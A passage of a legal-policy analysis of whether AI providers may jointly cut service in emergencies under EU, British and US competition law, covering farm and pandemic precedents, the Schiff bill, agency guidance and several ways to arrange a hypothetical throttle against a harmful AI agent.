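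EU legislation lets farmers make the kind of agreement that the beef processors could not. Article 222 of the regulation on farm markets allows the Commission to temporarily authorize agreements to stabilize a severely imbalanced market. In the spring of 2020, closed restaurants and canceled events left farmers with produce they could not sell, and the Commission used this power for three sectors. Altius' *EC has adopted temporary derogations from certain EU competition rules* lists what the Commission permitted for potatoes and flowers.

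| Sector | Start of the six months | What producers could agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Milk | April 1, 2020 | How much raw milk to produce |
| Potatoes | May 5, 2020 | Withdrawing potatoes from sale or giving them away, processing, storage, joint promotion, planning production |
| Flowers and live plants | May 5, 2020 | Withdrawing plants from sale or giving them away, joint promotion, planning production |

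The agreements were not allowed to undermine the EU's internal market and had to aim strictly at stabilizing the sector, as InforMEA's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/599* (2020) states for milk. The Commission could extend the authorization for another six months. It adopted the milk measure on April 30 but applied it from April 1, so the permission covered agreements farmers had already made that month.

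The milk regulation is the clearest European precedent for a lawful agreement to produce less. It even accepted that the agreements might support prices, whereas AI providers would have to deny that this was their purpose. But Article 222 covers only farm products, and the EU treaties give the legislature unusual freedom to decide how far competition rules apply to farming. AI providers have no equivalent law to rely on, though EU governments could create one because the treaties let them define how Article 101 applies in other industries.

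Permission alone may also achieve little, as an earlier milk crisis showed. The EU abolished its milk quotas in 2015, and prices fell. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/559* (2016) allowed dairy organizations to plan production together for six months, in the spring and summer when cows give the most milk. Farmers made little use of this. A farm that produced less lost income, while its neighbors gained from any rise in price. Later that year the EU offered farmers €150 million to cut their deliveries, at 14 cents for each kilogram of the reduction. Each farmer could then decide separately whether the payment was worth it.

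### The comfort letter to medicine makers

Outside farming, companies that wanted to cooperate during the pandemic could ask the Commission for a comfort letter, a statement that it does not intend to act against them, much like an American business review letter. On April 6, 2020, the trade association Medicines for Europe asked about a plan to prevent shortages of intensive care drugs. The Commission replied two days later with its first comfort letter in almost 20 years, according to Morgan Lewis' *The return of the comfort letter*.

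The companies wanted to forecast demand together, compare their stocks and spare capacity, and decide which factory should make which drug, so that they did not all make the same ones. In the European Commission's *Comfort letter* (2020), its head of competition accepted this on conditions. The cooperation had to be open to any manufacturer and end when the risk of shortages had passed. The companies had to keep minutes of every meeting and give the Commission copies of their agreements. An outside party or the association had to collect confidential figures and share only combined totals. The companies could not discuss prices or raise them by more than their costs justified.

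These conditions would suit an AI throttle well, except for the rule on combined figures, which might hide a provider that was not complying. The Commission's reasons would not apply to a throttle, because this plan was meant to increase the supply of drugs, as was the antibody makers' plan in the United States. A factory might have made less of one sedative, but only so that hospitals got more of the drugs they lacked. Providers could make a similar case for sharing machines after a data center failure, but not for serving fewer requests.

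The Commission's health officials had asked the manufacturers to talk to one another, and the Commission ran the forum where they did so. Under its 2020 guidelines, the Commission took into account whether a public authority had encouraged or required the cooperation, according to Mondaq's *EU temporary antitrust framework for essential cooperation*. European officials can therefore influence whether the Commission brings a case, but they cannot stop a customer from suing, because a comfort letter does not bind national courts. The Commission withdrew the guidelines in 2022, though companies can still ask it for informal guidance on new questions.

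### British exclusion orders

The main ban in Britain's Competition Act 1998 closely follows Article 101, but a minister can exclude an agreement, or a whole category of agreements, for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". An excluded agreement does not violate the ban, so the competition authority cannot fine the companies and customers cannot claim damages under it. The minister can backdate the order.

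When shoppers emptied supermarket shelves in March 2020, the UK government announced a competition law exclusion for groceries on March 19. The order took effect before the end of the month and applied retroactively from March 1. Supermarkets could share information about stock, lend one another staff and delivery vans, and coordinate opening hours and limits on purchases per customer. They could not exchange information about costs or prices.

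The purchase limits look like the caps an AI provider might put on each user, but the supermarkets were trying to spread the same amount of pasta across more households, not to sell less. AI providers that had lost machines could use a cap per user for the same purpose, while a throttle against attackers would leave some capacity unused.

The dairy exclusion of that spring is a closer match. Cafes had closed, and some farmers were pouring milk away. When ministers announced the measure in April, their examples of what it would allow included cooperation to reduce production temporarily. Farmers and dairies could also share labor and look for spare capacity to turn milk into butter and cheese. As with the hogs in the United States, though, much of the lost output had no buyer that could take it.

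A government can prepare an exclusion from competition law in advance, as Britain did for fuel. In 2012, when tanker drivers were threatening to strike, ministers made an order covering emergency cooperation between fuel suppliers. In September 2021, a shortage of truck drivers and a rush to fill up left many filling stations without fuel. The government activated its existing plan, which let oil companies share information and send fuel where it was most needed. A standing order for AI could work the same way, with a minister deciding when an emergency had begun.

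The British procedure is far quicker than section 708 because a minister does not have to hold public meetings or obtain a separate official's finding that nothing less anticompetitive would work. But if providers told a minister that only a joint 30% cut would stop an attack, nobody would have to check that claim before the order took effect. Providers that throttle first and hope for a backdated order take a risk, because the minister may refuse. A British exclusion also has no effect on Article 101, so it would not protect the same throttle in France.

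### Whether a foreign order is a defense in Europe

EU law has its own defense for companies that had no choice. In *Commission and France v Ladbroke Racing* (1997), a British bookmaker complained about French racecourse companies that gave a single body the right to run their off-course betting. The Court of Justice held that the competition rules apply only to what companies do on their own initiative. Companies are therefore not liable if national law requires the conduct or leaves no room for competition, but they remain liable if the law merely encourages the conduct or makes it easier.

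The Court applied this to output quotas in *Consorzio Industrie Fiammiferi* (*CIF*, 2003). A 1923 Italian law had created a consortium of match manufacturers, which divided production among its members. The Court ruled that a competition authority must disregard a national law that conflicts with the EU's competition rules. The authority cannot punish companies for what the law required before the authority decided to disregard it, but it can punish them if they carry on afterwards. The Court asked an Italian court to decide whether the law had left the manufacturers any room to compete over their quotas.

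An EU government that wants AI providers to cut capacity should therefore set each provider's cut itself. If it told the providers to meet and divide a 30% reduction among themselves, they might still be liable for how they divided it, and the order itself might conflict with EU law.

American providers would more likely be acting under an American order, and the cargo airline judgments of 2026 show how European judges would treat it. The defense covers the laws of countries outside the EU, but companies must prove that those laws required them to act as they did. The Scandinavian airline group SAS argued that a foreign government's regulation or encouragement should be enough, and the Court rejected this. SAS's defense succeeded only for flights from Thailand, where the aviation department had set the surcharge rate, as Macfarlanes explain, and failed for Hong Kong, Japan, India and Singapore.

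A voluntary agreement under section 708 would fail that test, because no company has to join. Four providers could follow the American procedure, have a complete defense in California, and still violate Article 101 by cutting service to customers in Germany. The American government's sponsorship might reduce their fines. In the airlines' case, the Commission reduced the fines by 15% because regulation in the industry could be seen as encouraging the airlines to coordinate prices.

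A binding American order to cut service by 30% would be a much better defense, even for cuts that affect European customers. SAS escaped liability for the Thai surcharge, which also applied to freight bound for Europe. But the order would have to require the cut in Europe. If it only limited the electricity that data centers in Virginia could use, a provider might comply by moving its European customers to machines in Ireland. Providers that agreed to throttle those customers anyway would be acting by choice. European officials could remove the doubt with an order of their own, perhaps under the EU's AI Act, which lets the Commission restrict access to a model.

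British law is stricter about foreign orders. The Competition Act protects agreements that companies make to comply with a legal requirement, but only if the requirement has legal force in the United Kingdom. A US government order would not normally qualify, so providers that planned together to throttle service to British customers would also need an exclusion order from the British government.

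## Proposed exemptions and guidance for AI companies

A British minister can exclude an emergency agreement from competition law within days. No American official has that power, and section 708 of the Defense Production Act is slow unless the government has prepared an agreement beforehand. AI companies and their supporters have therefore asked Congress and the antitrust agencies for rules written for AI. People on both sides tend to call all these requests an "exemption" or a "waiver", although the requests would permit very different things.

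Suppose four providers discover that attackers are using their models to break into hospital networks. Their executives need to discuss whether to cut capacity, their security staff need to compare what they know about the attackers, and somebody needs each company's load figures to plan the cut. The companies then have to carry out the cut by serving fewer requests. A law could permit the discussion but not the exchange of data, or permit both and still leave the cut illegal.

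| Measure | Talks about a joint cut | Sharing security data | Joint cut in output | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiver | Some safety conversations | Perhaps | No | Requested September 2026 |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | No | Yes, on cyber threats | No | Passed 2015, needs renewal |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Only within a joint venture | Only within a joint venture | No | Permanent law |
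| Schiff bill | Partly | Yes | Yes | Introduced July 2026 |
| New agency guidelines | Reassurance only | Reassurance only | Little help | Comments closed May 2026 |

### Permission to talk

Executives who discuss limiting service without agreeing to do so or exchanging sensitive figures do not violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, but a jury might infer an agreement if all their companies cut service the next morning. Amodei's request in September for a waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations" addressed that risk.

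No federal official has a general power to waive the Sherman Act, and under *Socony-Vacuum* an official's approval gives no immunity unless a statute authorizes it. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already provides a defense for what companies do to develop a voluntary agreement as well as to carry it out, so the President could protect discussions among AI providers by starting the procedure for such an agreement. The providers would have to accept officials at their meetings and a transcript.

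The companies' requests have also become broader. In a 2024 submission that Felstead quotes, Anthropic asked only for guidance on what safety coordination existing law allowed. By the autumn of 2026, according to Law360, AI companies were asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. Such an exemption would permit them to cut output, which Amodei's phrase about conversations does not cover.

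A law that protected only conversations could still let plaintiffs use them as evidence of an unprotected agreement. If four providers held a protected meeting about a 30% cut in service and then each made that cut, customers would argue that the providers had agreed to it at the meeting. Congress could bar plaintiffs from using the meeting as evidence, but a cartel could then plan price increases at meetings it claimed were about safety. Protecting only meetings that an official attends would reduce that risk.

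### Sharing data under the 2015 cybersecurity law

Congress has already dealt with a similar complaint about sharing security data. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) reports that in 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found some companies reluctant to warn competitors about cyberattacks because their lawyers had raised antitrust concerns. That April, the agencies said antitrust law was not an obstacle to legitimate sharing. Because doubt remained, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act 20 months later.

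That Act allows private companies to exchange information about cyber threats and defenses, and to help one another prevent, investigate or mitigate a threat, without violating antitrust law, provided they do so for cybersecurity purposes. The four providers could probably use it to share the network addresses used in the hospital attacks and the techniques the attackers' agents were using.

The providers could not safely rely on the Act for the throttle. It does not permit price fixing, market division or boycotts, nor exchanges of price or cost information, customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning". A message that one provider will serve 30% fewer requests from noon looks like competitive planning. The providers might call the cut "assistance" in mitigating a threat, but courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly, and this one was written for information sharing.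 The Act would not apply at all to a blackout caused by a heat wave.

It is uncertain how the 2015 Act applies to other AI risks. In a distillation attack, a developer sends a rival's model huge numbers of requests and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic caught Chinese laboratories using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges, according to *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026), a one-page summary of the senator's bill. Each account averaged under 700 exchanges, few enough to pass as an ordinary heavy user. Comparing accounts across companies would make the pattern easier to detect. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) sees some merit in the argument that the Act already covers relevant research shared between laboratories, but recommends that Congress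 say so expressly.

The Act also has an expiry date. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, Congress revived it that November, and it has since depended on short extensions. In July 2026, Schiff's office still described cyber threat-sharing as permitted by current law. A provider's lawyers would need to check that the Act is still in force before relying on it in an emergency.

### The joint research law

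The National Cooperative Research and Production Act has no expiry date. Congress passed the first version in 1984, when American companies said that fear of antitrust suits was holding back joint research, and extended it to joint production in 1993. Courts must judge a qualifying joint venture by the rule of reason. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, a successful plaintiff recovers only actual damages, interest and legal costs, rather than treble damages.

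Four providers could use this law to build a shared tool for recognizing attackers' agents. It might also cover joint tests of one another's models. But the law requires a formal venture, and Just Security points out that researchers who need to warn a competitor today often have no contract they could give notice of.

The Act does not protect a throttle. Its definition of a joint venture excludes agreements that restrict what the members produce outside the venture, as a throttle does. The Act also offers limited help for a common screening standard. A 2004 amendment extended the same benefits to organizations that write technical standards, but left the companies that help write them under the ordinary rules.

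Felstead proposes amending the Act to allow output restrictions "demonstrably linked to risk mitigation", through a process that is public, limited in time and open to review. If the limit on damages also applied to these restrictions, the providers in the earlier example of a 30% cut would owe roughly the $730 million overcharge plus interest and costs, instead of nearly $2.2 billion.

Rule-of-reason treatment would help the providers much less. The Act directs courts to consider factors that affect competition, and under *Professional Engineers* defendants cannot justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous, even under the rule of reason. The providers could escape the per se rule and still lose because their agreement protected hospitals rather than competition. An amendment meant to cover throttles would have to explicitly allow judges to count the safety benefit.

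### What the Schiff bill covers

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* goes further than either existing law. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced a House version the same day. Its sponsors present it mainly as a defense against Chinese distillation, but it would also let competitors limit output together.

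The bill applies to "non-Federal entities", a term it borrows from the 2015 Act. The term includes private companies of any size, as well as state and local governments. A cloud supplier, a small developer or a privately owned grid operator could therefore join an agreement with the largest AI companies. A foreign developer could join too, unless it counted as a foreign power.

The agreement must concern a "covered artificial intelligence security risk". The bill defines this as the potential for AI to do one or more of the following:

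- fall into the hands of China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, by theft, distillation or otherwise, or be developed or deployed by them, in a way that significantly threatens national security;
- substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
- disrupt critical infrastructure with a significant effect on security or on national public health or safety;
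- substantially weaken people's ability to monitor, control or shut down the AI;
- improve itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these results;
- be open to unauthorized access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

An attack on hospital networks through several companies' models fits this list well. The models would help operate a cyber weapon, and a nationwide attack on hospitals would disrupt critical infrastructure and endanger public health.

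It is less clear whether the definition covers a failing power grid. It includes AI's potential to degrade critical infrastructure during "training" or "use", and data centers that draw too much electricity could do that. Read literally, those words may be broad enough. But the rest of the list concerns theft, weapons and loss of control, and a judge could reasonably decide that a heavy electrical load is not an AI security risk, since a steel mill can strain the grid in the same way. If a heat wave had disabled two power stations, the plaintiffs would also argue that the weather had caused the shortage. Providers that want protection for grid emergencies should ask Congress to include those emergencies explicitly.

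### Two permissions with different limits

Section 3 of the bill gives companies two permissions. The first lets them exchange information or assistance about a covered risk in good faith. "Assistance" includes software, hardware, data and staff. The second lets them agree to reduce a covered risk by "delaying or otherwise limiting" the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI. A throttle limits use, so the second permission applies to it if the risk is a covered one.

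Before the companies begin a joint delay or limitation, they must send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice describing the risk and the scope of the restriction. The bill has no waiting period and does not require the department's approval. In the hospital attack, four providers could send the notice at 11:50 and start throttling at noon. FEMA's pandemic agreement, by comparison, took almost five months.

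The notice comes before the cut, so the status of the negotiations is unclear. Talks that lead to a properly notified cut are probably part of the permitted coordination. If the providers discussed a 30% cut for a week and then gave up, there would be no notice, and they would have to rely on the first permission and argue that they had only exchanged information about a risk. Load figures would probably qualify if the providers needed them to plan the defense. A company that receives such information must use it only for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses, which in practice means keeping it from the people who set prices.

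The bill's first permission, which covers information and assistance, excludes price fixing, market division, monopolization, boycotts and exchanges of price and cost information. These exclusions do not apply to the bill's other permissions. The one-page summary from Sen. Adam Schiff's office lists price fixing, market division and boycotts as conduct that "stays illegal", without mentioning this limit. The summary's column on what companies may do also leaves out joint limits on output.

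The bill has a practical reason for not applying the exclusions to the second permission. A joint cut tends to raise prices and may mean refusing some customers, so the exclusions would let plaintiffs attack almost any throttle as price fixing or a boycott. The bill also drops customer lists and future competitive planning from the 2015 Act's list, perhaps because companies cannot arrange a joint delay without revealing their plans. But because a higher price reduces use, four providers could claim that an agreed emergency surcharge was a way of "otherwise limiting" it. They would still have to prove that they had no substantial commercial purpose, and most judges would be skeptical. Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence saying that the second permission never covers an agreement on prices.

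The press release from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), describes joint limits as limits on "high-risk AI models". The bill does not restrict them to high-risk models, so providers could use it to limit an ordinary model that attackers had found useful.

### Proof, secrecy and injunctions

The bill's exemption would work as an antitrust defense, in which the company must prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk. The definition of "exclusive" allows other purposes for an "insubstantial part" of the action, which leaves room for a little commercial motive. The test is still stricter than the one in section 708, under which the plaintiff must prove a bad purpose.

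A company's purpose is a question of fact, so a judge would rarely dismiss a customer's lawsuit before the providers had handed over their messages. If the providers ended all free service during the attack but kept full service for their most profitable customers, they might have a security reason, since attackers can easily open free accounts. They would need records showing that the attackers had used free accounts. Otherwise, the plaintiffs could argue that saving money was a substantial part of the plan.

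A provider that failed to prove its purpose would still face treble damages. The exemption covers some state claims, because the 2015 Act's definition of antitrust laws includes state laws that are consistent with federal law. A state with stricter rules might argue that its law is inconsistent with federal law, so the exemption does not apply. Unlike section 708, the bill gives no defense against breach-of-contract claims.

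The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a joint limit if the companies cannot prove their purpose or if the limit is likely to increase AI security risks overall. A limit could easily increase those risks during a cyberattack. Hospitals' own security teams may be using the same models to find and repair the damage, and a uniform 30% cut could hurt them more than it hurt the attackers.

But providers could also act in good faith, without harming security, and still cut capacity far more than necessary. If a 10% cut would have stopped the attack and they chose 50%, the Attorney General would have no ground for an injunction unless the excess showed a different purpose. The bill does not require providers to choose the least restrictive measure, set an end date or keep a record of their meetings, and it does not require an official to supervise them.

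The department must keep the notice secret and may use it only to seek an injunction. Secrecy makes sense while attackers are looking for services that still work at full capacity. But the secrecy has no end date either, so customers might never learn that four companies had cut service by agreement. Publishing each notice a few months after the emergency would do little harm to security and would let customers check the companies' claims. With delayed publication, a firm time limit, and an outside engineer to monitor the cuts, the bill would suit a cyberattack better than any American procedure now available.

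The bill has no provision for past conduct, so passing it would not by itself protect the defendants in *Buist*. Like section 708, it would not affect European law.

Six Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the House version, which went to the Judiciary Committee. The bill-tracking service FastDemocracy (2026) listed no further House action by late August. Earlier in 2026, senators had also secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill, according to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Congress was still working on the final defense package in early December.

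### The agencies' inquiry into competitor collaborations

The Justice Department and the FTC can clarify their position without waiting for Congress. On February 23, 2026, they opened an inquiry (docket ATR-2026-0001) into replacing the guidelines on competitor collaborations that they had withdrawn in December 2024. The Justice Department (2026) said the comments would help it consider guidance "built on the prior guidelines". The agencies asked which subjects needed guidance and invited comments on new technologies and business models, including algorithmic pricing and data sharing, according to DLA Piper (2026). They later extended the comment deadline from April 24 to May 21, according to Pillsbury.

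According to Just Security, those who used the inquiry to ask for guidance on AI security included the research institute RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, the Law Reform Institute, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, and Alden Abbott of the Mercatus Center. The list includes free-market groups, which seldom ask regulators for more rules but may see guidance as a way to reduce the burden of existing law.

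The agencies had issued no guidance on AI security by early August. On November 17, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published the views of antitrust experts who were still discussing such guidance as something the agencies might provide.

Officials have given mixed signals about what new guidance would contain. In April the Trump administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. The same month Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space globally", but also wanted to make sure companies followed the rules on sharing information and collaborating (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)). Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against withdrawing the old guidelines in 2024, so he evidently does not oppose guidance in principle.

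Guidance could be useful for talks between companies and for sharing security data. The agencies could state, for example, that they would not challenge companies for exchanging details of attackers' accounts or for attending a safety meeting chaired by a government engineer. In-house lawyers could then approve a call between two security teams within minutes.

Agency guidance could do little to protect an agreed capacity cut. The agencies might say they would judge a short emergency cut under the rule of reason, but courts could disagree. Like a business review letter, guidance would barely reduce the risk of treble damages.

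### Whether legal doubt really deters safety work

The case for any of these measures depends partly on whether antitrust law is stopping companies from doing something useful. The most specific evidence is testimony, quoted in Just Security, from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, a safety organization whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meserole said that because of antitrust concerns, members had been cautious even in discussing how to identify distillation, and had "not had a conversation about how to counter it".

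In Felstead's second example, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 but concentrated on models they had already released. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have kept them away from unreleased models, where testing could prevent more harm. That is possible, though a company also has commercial reasons to hide its next model from its closest rival.

Much of this evidence comes from people who would benefit from a change in the law. Companies have an interest in blaming antitrust law for their failure to cooperate, even when they might not want to cooperate anyway. The Just Security article discloses that it was written by people from the Law Reform Institute, which advised the Schiff bill's sponsors, and concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. Still, Meserole's account is plausible, because a lawyer who approves an unnecessary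 phone call may expose the company to years of litigation but will rarely be blamed for forbidding a useful one.

OpenAI said in September that the companies could start without an exemption. The 2025 tests and the Forum's arrangements for sharing information among its members support this. If OpenAI meant joint testing and common safety requirements, its disagreement with Amodei is smaller than it looks, because those measures rarely need permission to cut output.

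OpenAI may one day need that permission to follow its own charter. The charter promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but Felstead observes that it plans to work out the details in agreements with the other project. An agreement between rivals that one of them will leave the market is a serious antitrust problem.

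Just Security gives a more immediate reason for permitting joint limits. A developer can delay distillation by first releasing a powerful model only to trusted partners. This achieves little if a rival sells a comparable model to everyone, because foreign laboratories can copy that one instead. The developers would have to agree to restrict access together, which resembles an output restriction. Throttling attackers raises the same problem when they can switch providers, so better information sharing would probably not solve either problem.

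### Objections to an exemption

Ferguson objects to the companies' motives. On September 15, speaking for himself and not the FTC, he said that when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, "all of my alarm bells go off" (Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Regulation can keep new competitors out, and an exemption can then let the established companies stop competing with one another. The administration expressed the same suspicion when it described the lobbying as "moat-digging".

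The objection is strong against a broad exemption for slowing development, which could last for years while the leading companies kept their positions. It is weaker against permission for a two-day throttle, since a newcomer loses little by waiting and the throttle creates no licensing requirement. The Schiff bill also lets small developers take part. But Congress would have to prevent repeated short throttles from becoming a permanent arrangement, and Ferguson could fairly point out that the bill contains no limit to prevent this.

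Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in the *Washington Monthly*, reject the companies' request as a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks instead. Without deciding whether they are right about the motive, Congress could attach conditions that would make an exemption unattractive to a cartel, such as an official at every meeting, a fixed end date and a public record of prices before and after the cut. Companies with a genuine safety purpose should find those conditions tolerable, so resistance would be some evidence of another motive.

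Most of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance. One warned that Congress could write rules that technology soon made obsolete, whereas agencies can revise or withdraw their guidance. Another preferred to leave the law alone and let a standard-setting organization handle safety. A third thought the agencies should answer requests for review promptly, and one contributor wished for more confidence in the current agencies. At least one was open to an exemption, fearing a "slippery slope" if companies coordinated explicitly without any special rule. The Chamber chose whom to invite, so these informed opinions do not show what antitrust scholars in general believe.

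Just Security replies that the country tried guidance first in 2014 and still needed a statute the next year. That is persuasive for sharing security data, where Congress mostly confirmed what the agencies already thought lawful. The history is less helpful to either side on agreed output cuts, because the 2015 Act never permitted competitors to sell less and its record cannot show whether permitting that would be safe. The experts prefer guidance, but guidance cannot legalize a cut that a court considers illegal per se. Someone who believes that AI providers should sometimes throttle together therefore has to support a statute or a government order.

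One contributor to the Chamber's survey favored regulation set in advance over any exemption, arguing that the major developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives. Regulation also has a legal advantage for a throttle, because an agency with power to order each provider to cut service would not need the providers to agree, and *Fisher* would protect companies that obeyed. Congress would first have to create that power, which is a larger task than passing a nine-page bill.

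## One emergency throttle, arranged seven ways

The same cut in AI service can be lawful or a felony, depending on how the providers came to make it. In the hypothetical emergency below, only the arrangement behind the cut changes.

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out long tasks by itself. A harmful one is using thousands of accounts at four competing providers of equal size. It breaks into companies' networks, steals payment details and uses them to open more accounts. When one provider closes an account, the agent moves the work to another provider. It uses about 2% of the computing that the four providers serve, but they can't yet tell most of its accounts from ordinary ones. Each provider cuts the computing it serves by 30% for 72 hours to slow the agent while security staff look for its accounts.

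### Cuts without an agreement

Suppose the government's cybersecurity agency publishes an alert, and each provider decides on its own to cut service. There is no agreement, so section 1 of the Sherman Act does not apply and no court has to choose between the per se rule and the rule of reason. A customer with guaranteed capacity might still sue for breach of contract, and the outcome would depend on whether the contract let the provider limit service for security reasons.

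The weak point is that four companies deciding alone would probably not all choose a 30% cut for 72 hours. One might cut 20%, and another might suspend only the customers who run agents. If the alert recommended 30% for 72 hours, the match has an innocent explanation. If it gave no figures, customers would ask how four companies arrived at the same ones. Under *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), customers who want to take a conspiracy claim to a jury need evidence that tends to rule out independent action, and identical figures with no public source would help them meet that standard.

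Alternatively, one provider announces its cut at ten o'clock and the other three match it by evening. This conscious parallelism is lawful even if all three were waiting to see what the leader would do. The leader has to announce a decision rather than an offer, because the FTC can challenge an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it.

Announcing a cut too early could also create antitrust risk. In 1992 the Justice Department sued eight airlines over the computer system they used to publish fares. The department alleged that an airline would post a fare increase with a future start date, watch whether rivals matched it, and then revise or withdraw it. The airlines settled. A provider that announced at ten that it might cut service by 30% at six, then changed the figure as its rivals responded, would invite the same accusation. It would be safer to announce the cut only when it starts.

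Either approach takes only hours, but neither assures a provider of what the others will do. If one of the four cuts by 30% and the rest do not, total service falls by 7.5% at most. If the others have spare machines, it may not fall at all, and the agent loses almost nothing.

### A shared monitor

Providers that want more assurance could set up a scheme in advance. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett designed one in *Coordinated pausing* (2023) for developers of the most capable models. As Felstead summarizes it, the scheme has five steps:

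1. Evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and pauses the development and release of similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar models.
4. The developers investigate the capability and add precautions.
5. They resume work only after meeting certain safety thresholds.

In a throttle, the trigger would be finding the harmful agent in a provider's accounts rather than a failed test, and the response would be the 30% cut rather than a pause. The throttle has one advantage, which is that it responds to an agent already doing damage. A failed test shows only what a model might do, and developers can argue about how likely that is.

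Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their scheme, which differ in what makes developers take part. With voluntary pausing, developers promise nothing and respond only to public pressure. With a pausing agreement, they sign a contract with one another. With a mutual auditor, each developer signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor. With pausing requirements, the law compels developers to take part.

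Alaga and Schuett's mutual auditor design corresponds to a throttle in which four providers each hire the same neutral monitor. Each developer promises to pause when its own model fails a test and also when the auditor reports that another developer's model has failed. The second promise causes the legal difficulty because it makes one company's output depend on a rival's test result. Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective tests that leave no room for discretion could support an argument for applying the rule of reason.

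Felstead also raises the possibility of treating the auditor as a standard-setting body, which a statute would subject to the rule of reason. That looks difficult for a monitor hired by four companies, because the statute requires open participation, a balance of interests and an appeals process. The statute also protects only the body itself, not the companies that take part.

In this emergency the providers could drop the second promise, because the agent is running at all four. Each contract could require a cut only when the monitor finds the agent in that provider's own accounts. All four would then make cuts without having promised to respond to a rival's problem. If the agent had reached only three providers, the fourth would keep full service until the agent arrived there. That delay would help the agent, but it may be worth accepting, because each provider could truthfully say it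 would have signed the contract even if no other provider had.

The monitor should also calculate each provider's cut from what it finds there. Four contracts with the same 30% figure would look like a common plan, and a court could infer an agreement among the providers, as the Supreme Court did in *Interstate Circuit*. The court might then apply either the per se rule or the rule of reason. The Justice Department, the FTC, state attorneys general and customers could all bring cases.

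The contracts and technical connections would probably take weeks or months to prepare, but the monitor could then trigger a cut within minutes. Some of the preparation may happen anyway. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with the embedded evaluators proposed in September. These auditors and evaluators could check a provider's accounts and confirm its cut without passing the figures to its rivals.

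### A direct pact

The four chief executives could instead agree on the cut in a video call, within an hour. This is Alaga and Schuett's pausing agreement applied to service, and Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would treat such a contract as a horizontal output restriction and hold it per se illegal.

Making the pact dependable makes the case against it easier to prove. As Felstead observes of pauses, commitment, notification, verification and penalties are what make them work, and they also establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are. The terms of a throttle pact would each help the plaintiff:

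- The 30% figure states how much less the four will sell.
- A duty to warn the others before restoring service shows that no provider is free to decide by itself.
- Usage reports show that each wanted proof of its rivals' restraint before continuing its own.
- A fine for exceeding the cap shows that the cut was an obligation to competitors.

Verification counts against the providers because ordinary cartels need it too. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that the main obstacle to collusion is secret cheating, since each member gains by selling more while the others hold back. Companies that decide alone have no agreement to cheat on, so they rarely need to audit one another. When rivals exchange usage figures and punish overuse, a judge has good reason to think they have made an agreement.

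The agreement itself is the offense, so the pact would be illegal even without these terms. Leaving them out would only make it harder to prove and easier to break. A provider that doubted its rivals might cut by 10% and claim 30%, and the agent would move to its machines. Once a statute protects the arrangement, the providers have reason to write detailed terms and keep records, which help them show that they stayed within what the law allows.

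The providers' best defense today is that the throttle is too unusual for the per se rule and was part of a joint security operation. That defense is weak after *NCAA* and *Professional Engineers*. The Schiff bill would give them a much stronger one if they could prove that their purpose was security.

Without such a law, the possible damages are out of proportion to what any one provider sells. Suppose each of four providers normally earns $100 million over 72 hours and keeps charging in full. On the simplest measure, customers lose 30% of $400 million, or $120 million, and treble damages come to $360 million. If three providers settle for $20 million each, the fourth could owe $300 million, because courts generally subtract settlements after trebling, even though its own customers lost only $30 million.

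### A federal request

If the Secretary of Homeland Security calls each provider to ask for the 30% cut, and each decides separately, there is still no agreement. The request helps the providers because it explains why they all chose the same figure on the same day. But if the Secretary tells the fourth provider that the other three have agreed and asks whether it will join, the calls start to look like a negotiation through a go-between.

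A careful official would therefore make the same request of every provider, preferably in public, and keep each provider's answer from the others. The arrangement would then hardly differ from a public alert that recommends a figure, except that it takes hours to organize, and it would give the providers no more assurance.

If a court did find an agreement, the request would not excuse it under *Socony-Vacuum*, a case against oil companies. Federal prosecutors would be unlikely to charge companies for doing what a cabinet secretary asked, but customers and state attorneys general could still seek treble damages. A governor's request would protect the companies only if it passed the *Midcal* test for state programs.

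### An approved voluntary agreement

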